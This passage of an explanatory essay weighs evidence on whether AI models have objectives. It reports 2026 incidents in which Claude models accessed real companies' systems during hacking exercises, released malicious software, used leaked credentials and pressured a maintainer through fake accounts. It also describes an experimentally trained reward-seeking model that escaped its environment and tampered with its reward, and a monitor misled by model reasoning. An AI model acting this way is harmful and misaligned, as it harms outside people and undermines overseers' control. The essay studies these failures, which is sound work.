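Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If every σ is 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time when the scores are 1 apart and 92% of the time when they are 2 apart.

The formula can describe a model well only if the model's preferences form a consistent ranking. A model that prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot has no such ranking, because its preferences form a circle. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in fewer than 1% of groups in the largest models. Larger models also had firmer preferences. Some of the values were disturbing, such as placing an AI's existence above human well-being.

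This is evidence against the claim that models only repeat unconnected opinions. It is weaker evidence that they have objectives, because the researchers measured what models said they preferred. A person can rank 500 holiday destinations consistently without planning to visit any of them. A model could have learned a consistent ranking from human text, as a fact about the character it is playing, and never act on it.

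Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0%. The following table applies one version of the measure, based on squared distances, to a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A:

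| The model's answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 95%, B 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Long attempts were also more inconsistent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like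 the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined many one-letter answers into an average ranking, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured how much attempts varied. In the example with scores 1 apart, the model has a perfectly consistent ranking but contradicts it in 24% of its answers. A model might also have a stable preference for finishing a task and still make unpredictable mistakes along the way. The first study is better evidence of what a model tends to favour, and the second of how reliably it acts.

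High error-incoherence also does not mean that a system lacks a goal. The model in the last row of the table pursues the right answer very reliably, but it has the highest score because its mistakes are not consistent. By the same arithmetic, an agent that does its job in 95% of runs and does something destructive in 5% would count as almost entirely incoherent. A company that ran it a million times would get 50,000 destructive runs. The result makes a long-term, hidden plan somewhat less likely in models like these, but it offers little reassurance if a single failure could be irreversible.

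### What models did when they reached real systems

In 2026, models took harmful actions outside the tests that were supposed to contain them. Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe.

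The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it blamed two faults in the models themselves. One was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

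In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that outside systems installed, then used credentials one of them leaked. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

Researchers also replayed parts of the record with changes. In one test, they added clearer signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A plain statement that it was on the public internet stopped the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise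 stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three steps earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that it had found a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Replays suggest that what mattered was permission:

| What researchers added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 continued to use the company's system |
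| --- | --- |
| Nothing | about 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | about 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | about 23%, mostly only reading |
| A direct instruction not to access it | 0% |

The models' behaviour fits an objective of completing the assigned task better than it fits unconnected habits. Over many hours, when one approach failed, they tried another. That weakens the third view, at least for models trained to do long tasks. But the objective was not very stable if a recent reminder could usually override it, even though slightly older reminders often failed.

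Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, the kind of objective that pessimists fear most, or that they worked together or tried to avoid oversight. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it found that its task was impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping, and it tried seven more times. An internal research model gave up in every replay in which researchers offered it an approved way to end the task soon after its target had gone offline. Both models would have had little reason to stop if they had wanted access to computers for its own sake.

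These negative findings depend on imperfect methods. Anthropic relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and on other AI models to classify it. Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts about the simulation. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged only about 1% of its actions. The monitor flagged about half when researchers showed it only the actions, their results and the user's messages, without the reasoning.

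### Lying to people outside the test

Mythos 5 behaved dishonestly towards a software maintainer in a separate AISI test in July 2026. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to pressure them (AISI, 2026). AISI says this caused no real-world harm. The evaluators had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that such actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs across all seven models tested, so nearly all of them came from Mythos 5.

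Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

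This is a serious problem for Wentworth's route to safety, in which a model learns what people value and later training uses that knowledge. Mythos 5 could often tell that an action would hurt someone, but that did not reliably affect what it did. It seems to have used deception to complete the task rather than to pursue a plan of its own, but the harm to the victim would be much the same.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulation of such incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because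 they more often recognised that they were in a test.

Some direct evidence also counts against the pessimists. In an earlier evaluation, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged safety research on its own initiative. But Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

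### How training may have produced the recklessness

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. One possible factor is that many of its training tasks used imitation websites and computers, so a model that concluded it was in a simulation during training was usually right. As in CoinRun, a model that avoided harming real people and one that assumed nobody was real could earn the same rewards as long as no real people were involved. The behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and became less common as training went on.

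A decision by the developers probably contributed too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks it could not complete without breaking a rule, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The other did not get this training and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier runs.

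Anthropic now considers removing those training tasks a mistake. In a later experiment that graded biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (lower is better), Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of the special training averaged about 2.8. Anthropic chose a model that asked fewer questions and seemed more helpful. Nobody there chose recklessness as an objective, and the existing tests did not show how much that choice of model would matter.

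This supports the middle position, that careful work can reduce the danger. But Anthropic learned which training tasks mattered by studying incidents that did limited damage, and developers might not get that opportunity after a large enough jump in capability.

### A model trained to seek reward

Several of these results point to the same possible objective, which is reward itself. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. The grader might be a program during training, an evaluator during a test or a monitor during ordinary use. A reward-seeking model may seek approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other objective. Without special prompting, unfinished versions of several frontier models have reasoned about what their graders would reward.

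Anthropic studied this by deliberately training a large model on 80 real training environments that it knew contained loopholes, without its normal safeguards against cheating. In simulated tests, the model escaped its restricted environment, stole access details, and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key, according to *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026). It was also willing to tamper with the program that calculated its reward.

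The starting version of the model had not made unauthorised attacks, so the training with loopholes very likely caused the change. Another comparison supports this. Anthropic built a simplified copy of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A Claude model trained to exploit loopholes carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight production models did.

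In CoinRun, an example of goal misgeneralisation, the reward was correct, but training could not distinguish the intended objective from another one. Here the reward itself was wrong, because cheating earned points that honest work did not. Varying the coin's position would not help if the game also rewarded the agent for tampering with its score. Developers have to find the loopholes or, as with inoculation prompting, limit what the model learns from exploiting them.

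The reward-seeking model only partly fit the pessimists' picture. It appeared well-behaved when there was no clear grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Researchers did not find it trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. But it did steal and break into systems, because doing so helped it score well on that task. A system whose objective ends with the task has much less reason to seek lasting power, but it can still be dangerous during the task.

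Anthropic built this model on purpose, so we can't infer from its behaviour how often ordinary training would produce one like it. The researchers chose environments with loopholes and left out protections that a developer would normally use, so the 38% figure is not an estimate of the risk from a typical model. But a real training run might contain loopholes that nobody has found. The researchers also knew what they had trained the model to do, so they knew where to look. The problem was hard to detect with ordinary safety tests, and a developer who had produced such a model by mistake might well have released it.

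The experiment also made reward an unusually good objective for the model to learn. Training on work that takes months, or training designed by other AI systems, could produce a different objective. None of the systems in these studies was a superintelligence, and greater capability could make their behaviour better or worse. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved better, so models do not necessarily become more reckless as they improve. But a sufficiently capable reward-seeker could take control of the people and computers that decide its score, while a less capable one might only be able to exploit a flaw in a test.
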